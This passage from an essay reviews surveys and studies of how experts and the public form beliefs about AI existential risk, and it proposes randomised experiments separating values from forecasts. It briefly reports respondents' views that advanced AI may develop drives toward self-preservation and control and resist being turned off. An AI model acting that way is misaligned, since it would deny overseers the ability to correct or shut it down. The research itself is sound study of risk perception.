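A more basic problem is that the reasons people give may not be what caused their beliefs. If dread led Smith to predict that AI will improve faster than people can respond, the models would still classify this as a forecast and might identify it as the root of his disagreement with Jones.

Counting only the roots also affects the main result. Evaluative clashes made up 16% of all disagreements about existential risk, close to the 16.6% of premises that were evaluative. They were clearly less common than expected only when the researchers counted roots alone. To identify the roots, the researchers did not ask the speakers but had a model judge from the text whether settling one disagreement would dissolve another.

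The researchers make no claim about why guests argue as they do. They also concede that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence. When a few labels didn't fit the five types, they counted disputes about evidence as evaluative, including one between the chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom over whether assigning probabilities was valid. Some of the 11.1% may therefore not be disagreements about values.

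They cite the 2023 adversarial collaboration as independent support, but that project didn't measure values either. Their results are much better evidence about which claims people defend in public than about what led them to those claims.

### Two clusters of experts

A survey can ask people about beliefs that they might not defend in public. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

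Field found two clusters of views. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

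The first group also knew less about AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation, had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. It accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

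These clusters of beliefs could come from information, if the arguments persuade people, or from values, if people who are already worried seek the arguments out. Some of the beliefs also follow from one another, since a system with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off.

Social ties are a third possible cause, because people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme. At most about ten of them answered, but they averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also knew the vocabulary much better, they could account for much of the correlation.

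The survey's closest measure of values was a question about when people should build artificial general intelligence. Those who answered "never" gave the statement that people can always turn AI off an average rating of 1.8, while those who wanted it soon gave it 3.4. The difference is large, but whether people want to delay a technology depends on what they think will happen as well as on what they value.

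Field also tested the effect of information directly by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could probably have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of how years of familiarity with a field affect beliefs.

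### Measuring values and forecasts in the same people

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, came closer to a direct test. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible developments, from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated how likely a random 15 of these were within ten years and, separately, how positive or negative each would be, "assuming this development comes true".

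Experts who rated the developments more positively also tended to consider them more likely, with a correlation of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54). Among the public, the correlation was 0.04 and not statistically significant. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and Liehner, 2024) also reports no significant relationship between how the public valued a development and how likely they considered it, after accounting for perceived risks and benefits. It appears to use the same public survey, so it adds little independent evidence.

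The experts' result could reflect wishful thinking, but it also has more ordinary explanations. People who expect AI to achieve a great deal may choose to work on it and come to like it. Chance may also have contributed, since someone who happened to draw 15 plausible and pleasant developments would give high ratings on both questions. The public's near-zero correlation could result from two opposite tendencies that cancel out. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI considered the developments more likely (0.21), and so did those who saw more benefit (0.14).

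These averages also combine good and bad developments, so they can't show whether people who dread a particular disaster consider it more likely. Brauner and colleagues could test this by comparing each person's two ratings of one development at a time, such as "AI will destroy humanity".

Researchers can also ask people how high a risk must be to justify a response. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Yet participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction should become society's highest priority. If people with lower thresholds also gave higher forecasts, their values might be affecting their forecasts, or the two might share a cause.

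### When a talk changes the forecast

Researchers could also try to change people's forecasts and see whether their values change too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event.

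The mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

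The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. That answer depends on both probabilities and values, so the increase doesn't show whether the audience came to see extinction as worse or only as more likely. The study had no control group, one of its two researchers was the speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

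The Harvard results complicate the link Field found between unfamiliarity and low concern. Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar gave higher estimates. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it probably included few sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments, like those who answered Field's survey.

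### A randomised comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned some people to a method designed to isolate values and others to an ordinary question about AI risk. An organiser could run such an experiment by first asking everyone how much they would give up to prevent several specific outcomes. A few weeks later, a randomly chosen half would give a probability that AI leads to an "extremely bad" outcome. The other half would privately forecast the specific outcomes, using neutral definitions.

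The organiser should then compare how strongly values predict forecasts in each half. If people who dread the outcomes most give higher forecasts in the first half but not in the second, the method has removed some influence of values, even if sceptics and worried forecasters still disagree widely. If the correlation were 0.39 with the ordinary question, as among Brauner's experts, and 0.10 with the other method, the organiser would need about 165 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LEAP's original panel of 339 experts would be just large enough.

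A second experiment could test whether dread raises forecasts. A random half of the participants would read a passage about how terrible a specific outcome would be, with no information about its likelihood, and then everyone would estimate its probability. If those who read the passage gave higher probabilities, their view of how bad the outcome would be had probably affected either the probability they believed or the one they reported. If they didn't, the organiser would have to check whether the passage had changed that view at all. Changing it may be hard, since Coleman and colleagues found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people considered preventing extinction.
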